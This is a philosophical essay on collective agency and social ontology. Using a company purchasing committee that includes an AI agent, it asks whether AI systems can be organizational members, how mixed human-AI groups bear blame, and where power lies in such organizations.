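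Authority of this kind is unequal, but the parties create it together. The joint commitment can also name an office instead of a person. Shapiro points out that this is useful when a leader leaves. If the crew have agreed only to obey Carol, they have no captain after she goes, but if they have agreed to obey whoever rented the boat, they know who comes next. In Gilbert's account, people can also be jointly committed without knowing each other as individuals. It can be enough that they have openly expressed their readiness as people of a certain description, such as residents of an island, and that this is common knowledge among people of that description.

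On Gilbert's account, members of an organization owe it to each other to respect the board's decisions. If Ben ordered from his favourite supplier after the board had chosen another, Ana would have the standing to rebuke him. If Ben were in the penumbra of Bratman's rule, she could only point out that he was breaking it and might get into trouble.

Shapiro objects that Gilbert's theory, like Bratman's, is "hypercommitted". Baker and Charlie care only about their pay and have no commitment to paint the house as a body. He adds that in her book on political obligation, she focuses mainly on when authority creates obligations and doesn't explain how authority can arise among alienated people.

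Gilbert can reply that a joint commitment doesn't require enthusiasm, since people who agree reluctantly, or even under threat, have still agreed. That answers the point about caring, but Baker made his agreement with Abel, not with Charlie. When Charlie threatened to quit, Baker had no standing to complain, though Abel may have had. So perhaps each painter is jointly committed with Abel but not with the other painter. Many companies may be like this, with each employee committed to the employer but only some employees committed to each other. Gilbert's account would still explain these people's obligations, but it wouldn't show that every employee is jointly committed to what the company intends.

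A manager can also have authority over someone who has never accepted it. Shapiro notes that an employee who has no intention of listening to his boss still has a boss. His explanation is that most of the other participants accept the plan that gives the boss her position. Gilbert can say that such an employee is subject to an authority that others have jointly committed to uphold. But unless the employee is a party to that commitment, it doesn't follow that he owes them obedience.

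### Ludwig's proxies

Kirk Ludwig wants to explain organizations without attributing mental states to them. On his analysis, "Germany intends to invade Poland" is about the intentions of individual members of the group. One difficulty is that a company can do things that hardly any of its members take part in. For example, when its lawyer signs a lease, the company has signed a lease, even though its other employees took no part.

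Ludwig calls this proxy agency: one person does something that counts as another person's or a group's doing it. According to Roth, Ludwig argues that all the members of an institution are agents of whatever it does. The lawyer's signature can commit the company only because its members accept her as its representative, and by accepting her they help make her pen stroke count as signing a lease. Ludwig uses Searle's idea that roles depend on collective acceptance, but he explains that acceptance through interlocking individual intentions to follow a shared plan, an explanation closer to Bratman's view.

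He can also explain how an institution survives when all its members are replaced. The phrase "the Supreme Court of the United States" works like "the President of the United States", which refers to different people at different times. The court as a whole consists of everyone who is ever a member, and what it does in a given year is what the justices of that year do. So the court that ruled against segregation was a group of people, though none of them sits on it today.

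It seems implausible to call the accountant an agent of signing the lease, especially if he opposed it. Bratman avoids this problem by denying that everyone in an institution acts together. Ludwig can reply that being an agent of the signing in this sense doesn't mean the accountant wanted it, decided on it or deserves any blame. That makes Ludwig's claim easier to believe but less informative, since it doesn't distinguish the accountant from the director who chose the building.

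The philosopher Brian Epstein argues that an institution's members, even taken together, may not be enough to explain what it does. Supreme Court justices can issue an opinion only because the Constitution and acts of Congress, which they didn't write, give their votes that effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some bodies can't act until an outsider, such as a sergeant at arms, convenes them. Explaining an institution's actions can therefore require looking beyond its members, but it doesn't require a group mind, because the people who wrote the Constitution were individuals too.

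### Three votes on two questions

An organization's judgment can also differ from its members' judgments, even when it is based entirely on their votes. Suppose the company will sign with a supplier only if the supplier is affordable (p) and reliable (q). It doesn't matter here whether the AI agent on the purchasing committee really judges anything, because the problem would be the same if a third manager cast its vote. The committee votes as follows.

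| | p: affordable | q: reliable | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| AI agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2 of 3) | Yes (2 of 3) | No (1 of 3) |

Each member's votes are consistent, but the majority's aren't. Most members accept p, most accept q, and most reject "p and q". This is known as the discursive dilemma, and the committee has two obvious ways out:

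- **Vote on the premises.** The committee votes on p and on q and then draws the conclusion. It signs, although only Ana thinks the supplier meets both conditions.
- **Vote on the conclusion.** The committee votes only on "p and q", and rejects the supplier by two votes to one. If the supplier asks what was wrong, the committee can't give a reason that most members accept, since most think it affordable and most think it reliable.

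A group can even reach a conclusion that none of its members believes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, three professors must decide whether a colleague gets tenure, which requires excellence in teaching, research and administration. Each professor thinks she is excellent in only two of these areas, and each has a different two in mind. Each area therefore gets two votes out of three, so she gets tenure if they vote on each area separately, even though none of them believes she is excellent in all three.

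A committee's judgment on a question therefore needn't match what most of its members, or even any of them, think about that question. Their views on the question don't even determine the committee's judgment. Suppose Ben and the agent had each voted no on both p and q. They would still have rejected "p and q", and Ana would still have been alone in accepting it. But the committee, voting on the premises, would now reject the supplier instead of signing. So the committee's judgment on "p and q" can't be reduced to its members' judgments on "p and q", because those are the same in both cases.

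Christian List and Philip Pettit use such cases to argue that groups can be agents with judgments of their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their critics, including Szigeti, reply that individuals do all the actual reasoning. People who commit to a voting procedure sometimes get a result they didn't expect or don't like, and explaining this doesn't require a further mind. The reply is convincing about minds, since a spreadsheet could combine the votes on p and q. But it doesn't restore the simple view that a group's judgment summarizes its members' opinions on the same question.

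The dilemma also doesn't refute the weaker view that the votes on p and q, together with the procedure, determine the committee's judgment. List and Pettit accept that a group's actions depend on its members in roughly this way, and Searle, Bratman and Gilbert can too. Searle could say that the outcome of the procedure counts as the committee's decision, Bratman that it is the output of a social rule, and Gilbert that the members are jointly committed to accept it. With the votes in the table, whether the supplier gets the contract depends on the committee's procedure, which its members may not have chosen.

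## Can an AI system hold an organizational role without sharing the organization's aims?

At Ana and Ben's company, the AI agent sends the orders after the purchasing committee has voted. Once it sends an order, the supplier loads a lorry and the company owes money, whether or not the agent intends anything. Some human employees may not care about the business either, such as the driver who fills in his mileage form only to get paid. But the driver has aims of his own and could come to share the company's, whereas the agent may have no aims at all.

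Suppose the company also hands its accounts, sales and delivery schedules to AI agents, until the only people left are Ana, Ben and one director. If members must have minds and the agents have none, the company has only three members, even though it still buys, sells and pays tax. Counting everything that contributes to the work as a member would include the agents, but it would also include the photocopier.

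The Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 workshop at Oxford, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, distinguished whether an AI system is like an organization from whether it can be part of one.

### A role with powers

The philosopher Dylan Brown argues that an AI system is a member of an organization if it fills an "agential role", a position with deontic powers to create or change institutional facts that count as the group's decisions or commitments. On his account, the system needn't be conscious, know anything or have any intentions. People can belong simply as persons who hold roles in the institution, so humans and AI systems qualify for membership in different ways.

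Suppose the company's rules make any order from the agent's account for up to £20,000 binding on the company, and let the agent decide when to restock and from whom. An order from the agent then creates a debt, just as Ben's signature would, so the agent is a member. The photocopier is not a member, because nothing it prints commits the company until somebody signs it. If the agent only forwards orders that the committee has already approved, it decides nothing and is more like the email server. The same software could therefore be a member of one company and a tool in another, which is plausible because what a person can do for a company also depends on her post.

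The account has more trouble with a short program that orders ten boxes of paper whenever fewer than five remain. Its orders bind the company too, and nobody approves them. Dylan Brown wants to keep simple artefacts out, and he could say that whoever chose the number five made the decision. But then an agential role requires more than conferred powers, because its holder must also use some judgement of its own. How much is a question about the system's abilities, so we can't answer it by reading the company's rules.

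On his account, whether an AI system is a member of a company also depends on the job it takes over. A human driver is a member, but the self-driving van that replaces her isn't, because driving doesn't commit the company to anything. An AI system that replaced a manager would be a member, because managing does commit the company.

### Placing an order without meaning to

Dylan Brown also argues that AI systems often perform declarations. A declaration makes something the case when the right speaker says it in the right setting, as when the chair of a meeting declares it closed. Brown's principle is that an AI system's output is a declaration only if it can change the social facts that a person could change by speaking in the same institutional setting. This is only a necessary condition, so to conclude that AI systems do declare things, he also needs to show that changing those facts in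 that setting is sufficient.

Some philosophers would object that nobody can declare something without intending to. Dylan Brown denies this, and ordinary mistakes give him some support. If Ben clicks "approve" on the wrong invoice, he has still approved it, and someone will have to reverse the approval. But Ben did intend to approve *an* invoice. His mistake shows that someone can make a declaration without intending that particular one, but not that something with no intentions can make a declaration.

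Another objection is that norms govern declaring and AI systems aren't subject to those norms. Dylan Brown replies that they are. For example, an order from the agent for £30,000 would exceed its authority. But a norm can apply to what a thing produces without binding the thing itself. An unsigned cheque is invalid, though the cheque hasn't done anything wrong. Leighton would say that the agent can track the limit on its orders without being accountable for keeping to it. That may be enough for its orders to change social facts. Someone who still finds "declare" too strong can say that the company declares its order through the agent, and the supplier would still get paid.

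### Partner or search engine?

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) starts from the group instead of its members. It argues that we make a category mistake if we judge a group's agency by whether each component has a mind. Humans and AI systems together can form a collective agent if they meet three criteria:

- **Goal alignment.** The components work towards a unified set of goals. An AI system does this by reliably acting as people have specified, without having to understand or value the goals.
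- **Functional complementarity.** The humans and the AI system contribute different abilities, and together they achieve what neither could achieve alone.
- **Stable interactivity.** They keep adjusting to each other over time, and they recover from errors.

Its main example is a team of human operators and autonomous drones that must choose, during a flood, between evacuating civilians and dealing with a fire that threatens nearby buildings. The AI system departs from the preset plan and prioritizes the evacuation, while the humans contribute moral judgement and can still change what the system does. Share-trading programs that exchange data but have no common goal wouldn't qualify.

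The purchasing committee could meet all three criteria. Ana and Ben know what the warehouse needs, the agent can compare thousands of prices, and each responds to the other's corrections. But a scholar and the search engine she uses every day might meet them too. The search engine serves her goal, does what she can't, and has worked reliably for years. If contributing to her thinking is enough to make something part of her mind, then so are servers she has never seen. The paper agrees that this would be absurd and calls the problem "cognitive bloat".

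It answers by distinguishing instrumental contributions, like a calculator's, from constitutive ones. In the main text, a component is constitutive if it is inseparable from the system's computational architecture and indispensable to how the system processes information. A note describes constitutive components as taking part in constructing meaning within shared norms.

These two tests give different results for the ordering agent. If the company has no other way to place orders, the agent is indispensable, but so is the network that carries its messages. If the agent has to help construct meaning, the network no longer counts, but we then have to ask whether the agent understands anything. According to the paper, AI systems lack semantic understanding. Mere tools can therefore pass the first test, and applying the second requires answering the question about minds that the three criteria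 were supposed to replace.

The medical examples raise the same difficulty. The paper requires "strong equivalence", in which human and machine processes become one system through continuous feedback in both directions. It says that diagnostic AI falls short of this because it can't understand a patient's emotions or ethical dilemmas. Yet it later gives, as an example of successful integration, a radiologist who learns how an AI system makes mistakes while the system learns from her feedback. If this system can't understand emotions or ethical dilemmas either, then it and the radiologist may not be a collective agent by the paper's own standard.

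The philosopher Niël Conradie makes the more modest claim that a human and a sufficiently interactive machine can form a collective even though the machine isn't an agent. His reason is practical. When people hand over part of their thinking to a machine and something goes wrong, it can seem that nobody is responsible. If the human and the machine form a collective, the collective can be responsible, and we needn't blame the machine.

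Conradie's proposal does not require the software to have a mind, but it fits the order-sending role badly. The agent is most interactive when it discusses the shortlist with Ana and least so when it sends orders overnight, yet the overnight orders are the ones most likely to leave nobody responsible.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, object to similar arguments about corporations, and their objection also applies to his practical reason. A bad event doesn't create a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody must carry. If the agent orders a thousand pallets instead of a hundred, perhaps nobody is to blame. The company still has to decide who pays, but it can do that without treating Ana and the agent as a collective. And if such a collective had to pay, the money could come only from Ana or the company,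 because the agent has none.

### When a group behaves like one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, treat a group as a collective agent when one can predict what it does by viewing its joint actions as rational and directed at a goal, regardless of what goes on in its members' minds. They acknowledge that agency may involve more than this.

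To make the idea precise, they compare two causal models. The detailed model represents each member's decision, the circumstances, and the policy behind each decision, which can change when other things change. The simplified model replaces several members with one decision-maker. A function τ translates outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simplified one. Another function, ω, translates interventions, such as a tax that changes what members prefer. In simplified notation, the second model is a valid abstraction of the first if, for every intervention y that ω covers:

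> P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

V stands for the outcomes in the detailed model and V* for those in the simplified one. The simplified model must correctly predict what happens both when someone interferes with the group and when nobody does. The group is a collective agent if the single decision-maker in a valid simplified model is rational relative to some goal. Usually this means that it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in every circumstance, where utility is a numerical measure of how well an outcome serves the goal.

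This would count a photocopier as an agent, since anything maximizes the utility of a being that is indifferent to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy, or way of behaving, changes with the circumstances. They also prove that, under certain conditions, parts whose policies never change can't make up a non-trivial agent. A photocopier responds when someone presses the button, but it would respond in the same way if copies became useless, so a roomful of photocopiers wouldn't be a non-trivial agent. The proof doesn't rule out a photocopier being part of a group whose other parts do adapt.

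Their first example is an actor-critic, a machine-learning system with two parts. The critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest. Neither part is trying to get the reward, yet Jørgensen and colleagues prove that in a simple one-step case the two together behave like a single agent that maximizes it. Similarly, in the nearly automated company, one agent might only try to forecast savings accurately, and another might only place the orders with the best forecasts. Together they would cut the company's costs, although neither had that aim.

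Sharing an aim isn't enough to make a collective agent either. In another of their examples, two players have the same goal and each chooses 0 or 1. They get two points if both choose 1, one point if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. If both choose 0, neither can improve the result by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would pick 1 for both. The players therefore don't count as a collective agent if each merely responds as well as possible to the other's choice, but they do if each chooses as though moving first and correctly expects the other to follow.

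Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tested how well a model that treated each country as one agent predicted the result. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the result for unchanged preferences.

| Voting rule | How the country decides | Change in error against the baseline |
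|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the best total | 95.0% lower |
| Median | The median vote wins | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 9.3% higher |

How close the same citizens come to forming an agent can therefore depend heavily on the rule. But the model fits badly under the random dictator because the dictator keeps changing. It would fit perfectly if each country had one permanent dictator, because in this simulation a citizen's preferences have the same mathematical form as a country's. Each country would then count as an agent, even though 995 of the 1,000 citizens had no say.

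If the company's orders respond to prices and stock as a careful buyer's would, the company counts as one agent. The simplified model would be the same if a clerk placed identical orders by hand, so here too it cannot be used to tell whether the ordering software is a member of the company or a tool.

### Are companies and AI systems alike?

Christian List holds that organizations and AI systems are parallel kinds of non-human agent, since both can pursue goals and make decisions that affect people. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* reports his view that an AI system which makes high-stakes decisions by itself, or operates freely in an uncontrolled environment, is a genuine decision-maker. A company can already appoint another company to buy goods for it. If List is right, appointing an AI agent may be similar, since neither appointee is human.

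Bhargava and Velasquez reject the parallel between companies and AI systems, at least as a guide to moral responsibility, because companies consist of people and act through them. They imagine an AI system that approves mortgages in a racist pattern because a racist programmer wrote it. The system would keep doing this even if the programmer gave up his racist beliefs, whereas the members of a racist group would start to remove its racist policies if they all gave up theirs.

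They add that a company's dependence on its members usually excuses it. They compare the company to a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist controls, because it can act only as its members direct. An AI agent doesn't need its programmers to act, so it doesn't have this excuse. The comparison with the neuroscientist is too strong, though, because a company's procedures can also block what a member wants, as when the committee outvotes Ana.

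Other philosophers draw the opposite contrast, because they are concerned with makers' control over the machine rather than members' control over the company. *Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that designers determine a machine's choices in advance, much as if they were covertly manipulating a person, and that collectives avoid this problem because they depend on humans. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) likewise argues that a robot's history would deprive it of the autonomy that responsibility requires, even if it had every other capacity of a moral agent.

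Bhargava and Velasquez say that everyone in the debate accepts that companies can act only through humans. The order-sending role casts doubt on that premise. When the agent chooses a supplier at three in the morning and commits the company to pay, no human carries out the company's act. But the agent doesn't act entirely on its own, since its message counts as an order only because people gave it that role. The agent also changes the mortgage example, because a mixed organization can fail to change when its human members do. If Ana, Ben and the director all gave up a prejudice against foreign suppliers, the agent might go on excluding those suppliers until somebody noticed.

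### Where the humans have to be

Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, accepts that AI agents can be members of groups and asks when such a group deserves blame. We don't think a dog is morally guilty when it dirties the carpet, because it can't grasp moral matters. He thinks a company can grasp them through its human members, and that it doesn't automatically lose this ability when AI agents join. But he argues that a group is culpable for an act only if it could apply its moral understanding to that particular act, which requires humans to play an appropriate role in producing it.

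Suppose the agent orders from a supplier whose own documents show that it uses forced labour. If Ana, the director, sees those documents and has a day to stop the order, the company can use her moral understanding to judge the purchase. If the agent finds the supplier and places the order overnight, and nobody could have known, her moral understanding can't affect the purchase, and the company may not be culpable for it, however bad it was.

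Storrs-Fox leaves open exactly which roles humans have to fill. Giving someone an "approve" button isn't enough. If Ana has to approve 300 orders before lunch, she is part of the process but can't really think about any of them. She would need the relevant information, enough time to consider it and the authority to say no. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* describes a similar risk in a hiring committee whose members stop questioning an AI system's biased ratings of job applicants.

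One might reply that the company is still to blame because it chose to let the agent order without supervision. We blame a drunk driver for a crash he could no longer prevent, because he chose to drink. This reply is fair, but it makes the company culpable for a careless arrangement, and possibly for what it could foresee would follow. If the company had taken every reasonable precaution, there would be no earlier fault. Bhargava and Velasquez similarly distinguish responsibility for designing an organization in a certain way from responsibility for a particular thing it does.

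Storrs-Fox objects to ignoring the AI agents and blaming the humans as a group, because the humans may not be a group agent by themselves. The left-handed employees of a company don't have goals as a group or act together, and replacing all the right-handed employees with AI agents wouldn't change that. His objection works well for a large company whose remaining humans work in separate departments, but less well for the purchasing committee, because Ana and Ben can share an intention without the AI agent.

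Collins gives a further reason why human members matter, arguing in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights* that a group needs something like sentience to be blameworthy and gets it from its members. Dylan Brown also thinks a mixed group can have moral properties only if members capable of morality are suitably spread across its roles and remain connected to what it does. He can therefore count the ordering agent as a member and still agree with Storrs-Fox that a company full of such members might be blameless for almost everything.

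### What Searle, Bratman and Gilbert could accept

Searle can accept most of what Dylan Brown says about roles. People can give a piece of paper the status function of money, so they can also give a status function to the agent's messages, and "a message from this account counts as the company's order" fits his formula. But a role like Ben's also carries duties, and on Searle's view something without a mind can't recognize a duty. He would have to class the agent with the banknote, which has a status but no duties, and assign people the duties that go with ordering.

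Searle could treat declarations in the same way. The company has declared in advance that messages of a certain kind are orders, and the agent merely produces one. He can't accept that a human and a machine have collective intentionality just because they work well together, and he would regard the causal definition as a useful way to predict what groups do that doesn't describe their minds. The drawback is that nearly everything the automated company does happens through things that aren't members of it. Searle can accept this because the company's status depends on recognition by suppliers, banks and courts as well as by its own staff.

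Bratman's account most easily allows the agent to fill the role, because a company's procedures can give the company an intention to buy from Zoe that neither the accountant nor the agent has. Bratman would still require more than the causal definition does. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that even a market of buyers and sellers might count as a collective agent, but a market has no procedure for settling what it will do.

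Bratman's account faces a problem when AI agents replace the directors as well. On his account, social rules need a kernel of people who share a policy of following them. Without that kernel, the company's procedures are only a regular pattern in its software. Bratman could say that something in the agents functions as a shared policy, but then he would be treating them as participants and not just as occupants of roles. Or he could look for the kernel outside the company, among its shareholders or the officials who enforce company law.

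Gilbert can say that Ana, Ben and the director are jointly committed to accept whatever the agent orders, just as they could be jointly committed to abide by a coin toss. The agent's orders then bind them even though the agent is not a party to the commitment. She can agree that the agent holds a role, but not that the role makes it a member of the plural subject, whose members owe things to one another. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* suggests that a hybrid group needs something like joint commitment to have real binding force. Gilbert would agree, but none of the paper's three criteria tests whether an AI system is ready to commit itself.

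None of the three accounts is a theory of blame, so all three philosophers could accept Storrs-Fox's condition. For Gilbert, it would separate failing to meet an obligation from being morally to blame, which people often confuse. Suppose the agent cancels an order overnight and breaks the company's agreement with Zoe. The company has failed to do what it owed her, and she has standing to complain, even if no human was in a position to prevent it and the company isn't morally to blame.

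Gilbert's account runs into a problem if Ben and the director resign. A joint commitment takes at least two parties, and Ana would have no one left inside the company to be jointly committed with. The agents would still send orders and Zoe would still deliver pallets, but any commitment behind those orders would have to be between Ana and people outside the company, such as its shareholders or Zoe.

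## Where does power lie in an organization of humans and AI systems?

Suppose Searle is right about machines, and Ana and Ben are the only members of the purchasing committee who intend anything. It is tempting to conclude that they are in charge, however much of the work the AI agent does. The reasoning goes like this:

1. An organization's aims exist only in or through the minds of its participants.
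2. AI systems aren't participants.
3. So the power in an organization of humans and AI systems belongs to its humans.

The first claim defines individualist theories, and the second depends on the tests that Searle, Bratman and Gilbert set for participants. But neither claim is about power, so the conclusion doesn't follow even if both are true. The argument also needs the premise that power over what an organization does belongs to those whose intentions make up its aims.

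That premise fails even in organizations with no machines. A blackmailer who forces Ben to vote for a certain supplier has power over the committee, though he has no part in what it intends. Ana may share the committee's aim wholeheartedly and lose every vote. Shapiro opens his paper on large organizations with a passage from *Capital* in which Marx says that capital, not the wage-labourers, brings about their cooperation, and that they encounter the connection between their tasks as the capitalist's plan and authority. Even someone who rejects Marx's economics can agree that the workers in a shirt factory might share an intention to finish an order while the owner, who doesn't care about shirts, decides whether the factory will open next week.

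A weaker premise is more plausible. If an aim exists only in people's minds, those people can end it by giving it up, though on Gilbert's account they have to give it up together. But the activity can continue after the aim ends. Ana and Ben could both lose interest in a purchase on Friday evening, and the agent would still send the order on Saturday unless somebody stopped it.

### Does power require intention?

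Searle comes closest to supplying the missing premise. Slightly simplified, his definition of power over people in *Power*, a chapter of *Making the Social World* (2010), is that A has power over S with respect to an action if A can intentionally get S to do what A wants, whether S wants to or not. Parietti (2015) quotes the definition in *On the Concept of Power*. Loddo, in *The Background Power in Searle's Social Ontology*, identifies two constraints that go with it: nobody exercises power without intentionality, and anyone who claims to have found a case of power should be able to say exactly who has it, over whom, and to get them to do what.

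On Searle's definition, an agent without intentions has no power over anyone. But the blackmailer has power over Ben, because he can intentionally get Ben to vote as he wants. So the definition supports the premise that only beings with intentions have power over people, but not the premise that only those who share the organization's aims do.

Searle's definition also has trouble with effects that nobody intends. Suppose the agent often writes to suppliers at night and drops any who take more than an hour to answer. Nobody at the company chose this or knows about it. Zoe notices the pattern after losing two contracts and hires a night clerk. On Searle's definition, nobody has exercised power over her, although she now pays a clerk's wages because of how the agent behaves.

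Loddo raises a similar problem about what Searle calls Background power, the uncodified and often unconscious pressure to conform that members of a society put on each other. For example, someone behaves strangely, another person can't help laughing, and the first one stops. The laughter works as a sanction, but the person laughing doesn't mean to punish anyone. Loddo suggests that this person is an instrument of Background power and doesn't exercise it.

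Searle could say that the agent is an instrument too, but it is hard to say whose, since nobody used it to make Zoe hire a clerk. A better reply is that he defines power by what people *can* do. Ana could have demanded quick answers at night, and Zoe would have given them to keep the contract. So Ana had power over Zoe all along, but this unused power doesn't explain what changed Zoe's behaviour.

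On Robert Dahl's older definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. This definition leaves out intention, and according to Parietti it may still be the standard one in political science. The agent has power over Zoe if A can be a machine, but if A can be anything, so does a snowstorm that gets her to pay someone to clear her yard.

A useful definition of power in organizations would exclude the snowstorm without assuming that only minds can have power. The storm would have come whatever Zoe did, whereas the agent steers the company towards fast suppliers by dropping slow ones. One could say that something has power in an organization if it can steer outcomes in this way as circumstances change, whether or not it has a mind. Followers of Searle can refuse to call this power, but they would still need some word for it, because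 Ana has good reason to want to know what is steering the company.

Peter Morriss treats power as an ability, and Parietti credits him with the clearest statement that "power over" depends on the wider notion of "power to". Ana's power over Zoe counts as power only if it is the power to do or obtain something. Morriss also warns against what he calls the exercise fallacy, the mistake of recognizing power only when someone visibly uses it. Someone making this mistake would overlook Ana's power over Zoe, because Ana hasn't used it.

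Parietti objects that nearly all these definitions are circular, since "can" means "has the power to". He argues that power is a condition under which certain things are possible, not a thing we could observe. The circularity matters if we want to explain power to someone who lacks the concept. But we can compare Ana with the agent just by finding out what each can bring about.

The philosopher Åsa Burman thinks theories of the social world have focused too much on deontic powers, such as Ben's right to sign orders. She adds "telic power", which people have or lack because others measure them against an ideal. Two managers may have the same formal rights, but colleagues may listen to only one because he fits their idea of a good manager. Telic power can reinforce deontic power or conflict with it. In *Nonideal Social Ontology*, a review of the book in which Burman develops the idea, Thomasson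 describes it as part of a shift away from "ideal" theories in this field.

The AI agent could have a good deal of telic power. If Ben thinks that a good buyer is tireless, impartial and quick with figures, he may follow the agent's recommendations and discount Ana's, although the agent and Ana each have one vote. The agent doesn't have to intend this or even be as impartial as Ben believes. Telic power depends on human attitudes, since Ben has to hold the ideal, but he doesn't have to share an intention with the agent and may not realize how often he defers to it.

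### Three votes, then five

With three votes and majority rule, Ana decides the outcome whenever Ben and the agent disagree. Ben and the agent can each vote for or against a supplier, and they disagree in two of the four possible combinations. Ana is therefore decisive in half the cases, and so is each of the others. This measure of voting power, usually named after Lionel Penrose and John Banzhaf, counts every combination of votes equally and does not depend on what anyone intends.

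Now suppose the company adds two copies of the agent, each with a vote. All three run the same model on the same instructions and price lists, and always vote alike. They have three of the five votes, so they win every time. Ana and Ben are never decisive, although they may be the only members who intend anything.

The result depends on the copies voting alike. If all five members voted independently, each would be decisive whenever the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16 ways those four can vote. The company could also protect Ana and Ben by requiring four votes out of five, because the copies would then need support from at least one of them.

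| Arrangement | Ana decisive | Ben decisive | Agents decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members, two votes needed | 2 of 4 cases | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Five independent members, three votes needed | 6 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 6 of 16 for each agent |
| Ana, Ben and three agents that vote alike, three votes needed | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 for the bloc |
| The same members, four votes needed | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 for the bloc |

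A coin with the third vote would also be decisive in two cases out of four, yet nobody thinks a coin has power. This is a good reason not to treat the numbers as a complete measure of power, because they measure which votes the outcome depends on but not what those votes depend on. Nobody can control how a fair coin lands, so letting one decide a vote takes power away from Ana and Ben without giving it to anyone else.

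But someone may be able to control how the agents vote. If the software firm that provides them can make all three prefer a certain supplier by changing one line of their instructions, the firm controls the committee. Humans then have the power, but not the humans whose intentions make up the committee's aim. If Ana writes the instructions, she controls four of the five votes, and only Ben has lost power. If nobody can direct or predict how the agents will vote, no human has the power that Ana and Ben have lost. Searle would have to say that nobody has that power, but on an ability account the agents might have it.

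### The suppliers nobody votes on

Suppose the company goes back to one agent and takes away its vote, but still lets it draw up the shortlist. Only Ana and Ben can now vote, and both must approve a purchase. Twenty suppliers make offers and the agent lists three, so it rules out seventeen before the vote and leaves Ana and Ben only two to rule out. To get the contract for Zoe, the agent only has to list her with two suppliers who are slower and more expensive. Ana and Ben will then both vote for her.

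Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized Dahl's approach for overlooking this kind of power. As Parietti explains, they argued that powerful actors can keep some outcomes from coming up, for example by covertly shaping the agenda. Someone who studied only the committee's votes would conclude that Ana and Ben were in full control, since they win every vote unopposed.

The shortlist gives the agent less power if Ana can open the full list of twenty suppliers, has time to read it, and can add one to the shortlist. She can then overrule the agent with some extra work, but she also needs a reason to look. If the three listed suppliers always seem adequate, she may never open the full list, and then her right to add a fourth won't affect what the company buys.

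Steven Lukes adds a third dimension, in which power shapes how people perceive their options. Suppose that for two years the agent's summaries have begun with delivery times and mentioned working conditions only in an appendix. Ana may come to think that a good supplier is simply one that delivers fast. She would then choose the same three suppliers herself, even from the full list.

Searle's account has difficulty with such cases. Loddo quotes Searle's remark that nobody is exercising power over him as long as he doesn't want to dress in a way his society forbids. Loddo replies that if Searle had lived in Rome around 509 BC, he would probably have happily worn a toga, which looks much like a dress. Social rules influence what people want as well as what they do. But if everything that influences what Ana wants has power over her, then her parents, her school and the weather do too. Lukes's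 kind of power is therefore hard to establish. We would need evidence of what Ana would have wanted if the summaries had been different, which the company could get by changing the order of the summaries for some of its buyers.

The shortlist also shows that power over other people's options doesn't require participation. *Collective Intentionality and Causal Powers* considers a range of relations between collective intentionality and social power, including the minimal kind of collective intentionality that may underlie social norms. If the relation varies from case to case, no single premise will let us infer one from the other. It is more useful to ask separately who sets an organization's aim, who can revoke it, who makes decisions within it, and who can be held to it.

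### When people stop going along

Searle considers the power to revoke the most important of these. The main claim of his *Language, Social Ontology and Political Power* is that all political power, "though exercised from above, comes from below". Presidents and local party bosses have their powers only as long as people accept their status. Even Hitler and Stalin could never take that acceptance for granted and had to maintain it with rewards, punishments and terror. Searle thinks communism and apartheid collapsed mainly because large numbers of people withdrew their acceptance.

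If the agent isn't a participant, its authority to order supplies depends in the same way on people who could stop recognizing it. But Ana can't end that authority just by changing her mind. Searle observes that political power depends on individuals collectively, so each of them typically feels powerless. The people whose recognition matters also include outsiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what makes up an institution from what keeps it in existence. Judges make up the Supreme Court, but the Court also needs citizens to accept its authority. Suppliers and banks similarly help keep the agent's authority in existence by treating its messages as the company's orders.

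Searle contrasts deontic power with brute power, like that of his car engine, and thinks using the same word for both is almost a pun. The agent may have both kinds. Suppose Ana and Ben announce that the agent's messages no longer count as orders. This ends its authority within the company, but if nobody changes its passwords, it can still send messages that suppliers' computers accept, and the suppliers will keep sending pallets. To stop the agent, someone has to cut off its access as well as withdraw recognition.

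Searle rejects the slogan that power grows out of the barrel of a gun. He argues that a gun is socially useful only to members of an organized group, who must first have collective intentionality. That was a good reply when every organized group consisted of people. A director can't run a company if her drivers, clerks and accountants all refuse to work for her. If AI agents do those jobs, she can lose the acceptance of everyone in the building and still run it, provided the banks, courts and suppliers go along. Automation could therefore weaken the power people have over their leaders, even if AI systems have no minds or desires. In this example, that power moves to another human being, the director.

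If AI agents were participants in Searle's sense, they could recognize statuses, and their recognition would presumably help sustain those statuses. If three people in a company with a thousand such agents stopped accepting the existing arrangement, most of the company's members might still accept it. As participants, the agents would also meet the intentional part of Searle's definition of power, but to have power, each would still need to be able to get someone to do what it wanted.

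### Keeping the rules and filling in the scores

On Bratman's account, a company's intentions come from its procedures. To find who holds power in a company, we therefore have to ask both who sustains its procedures and who supplies their inputs.

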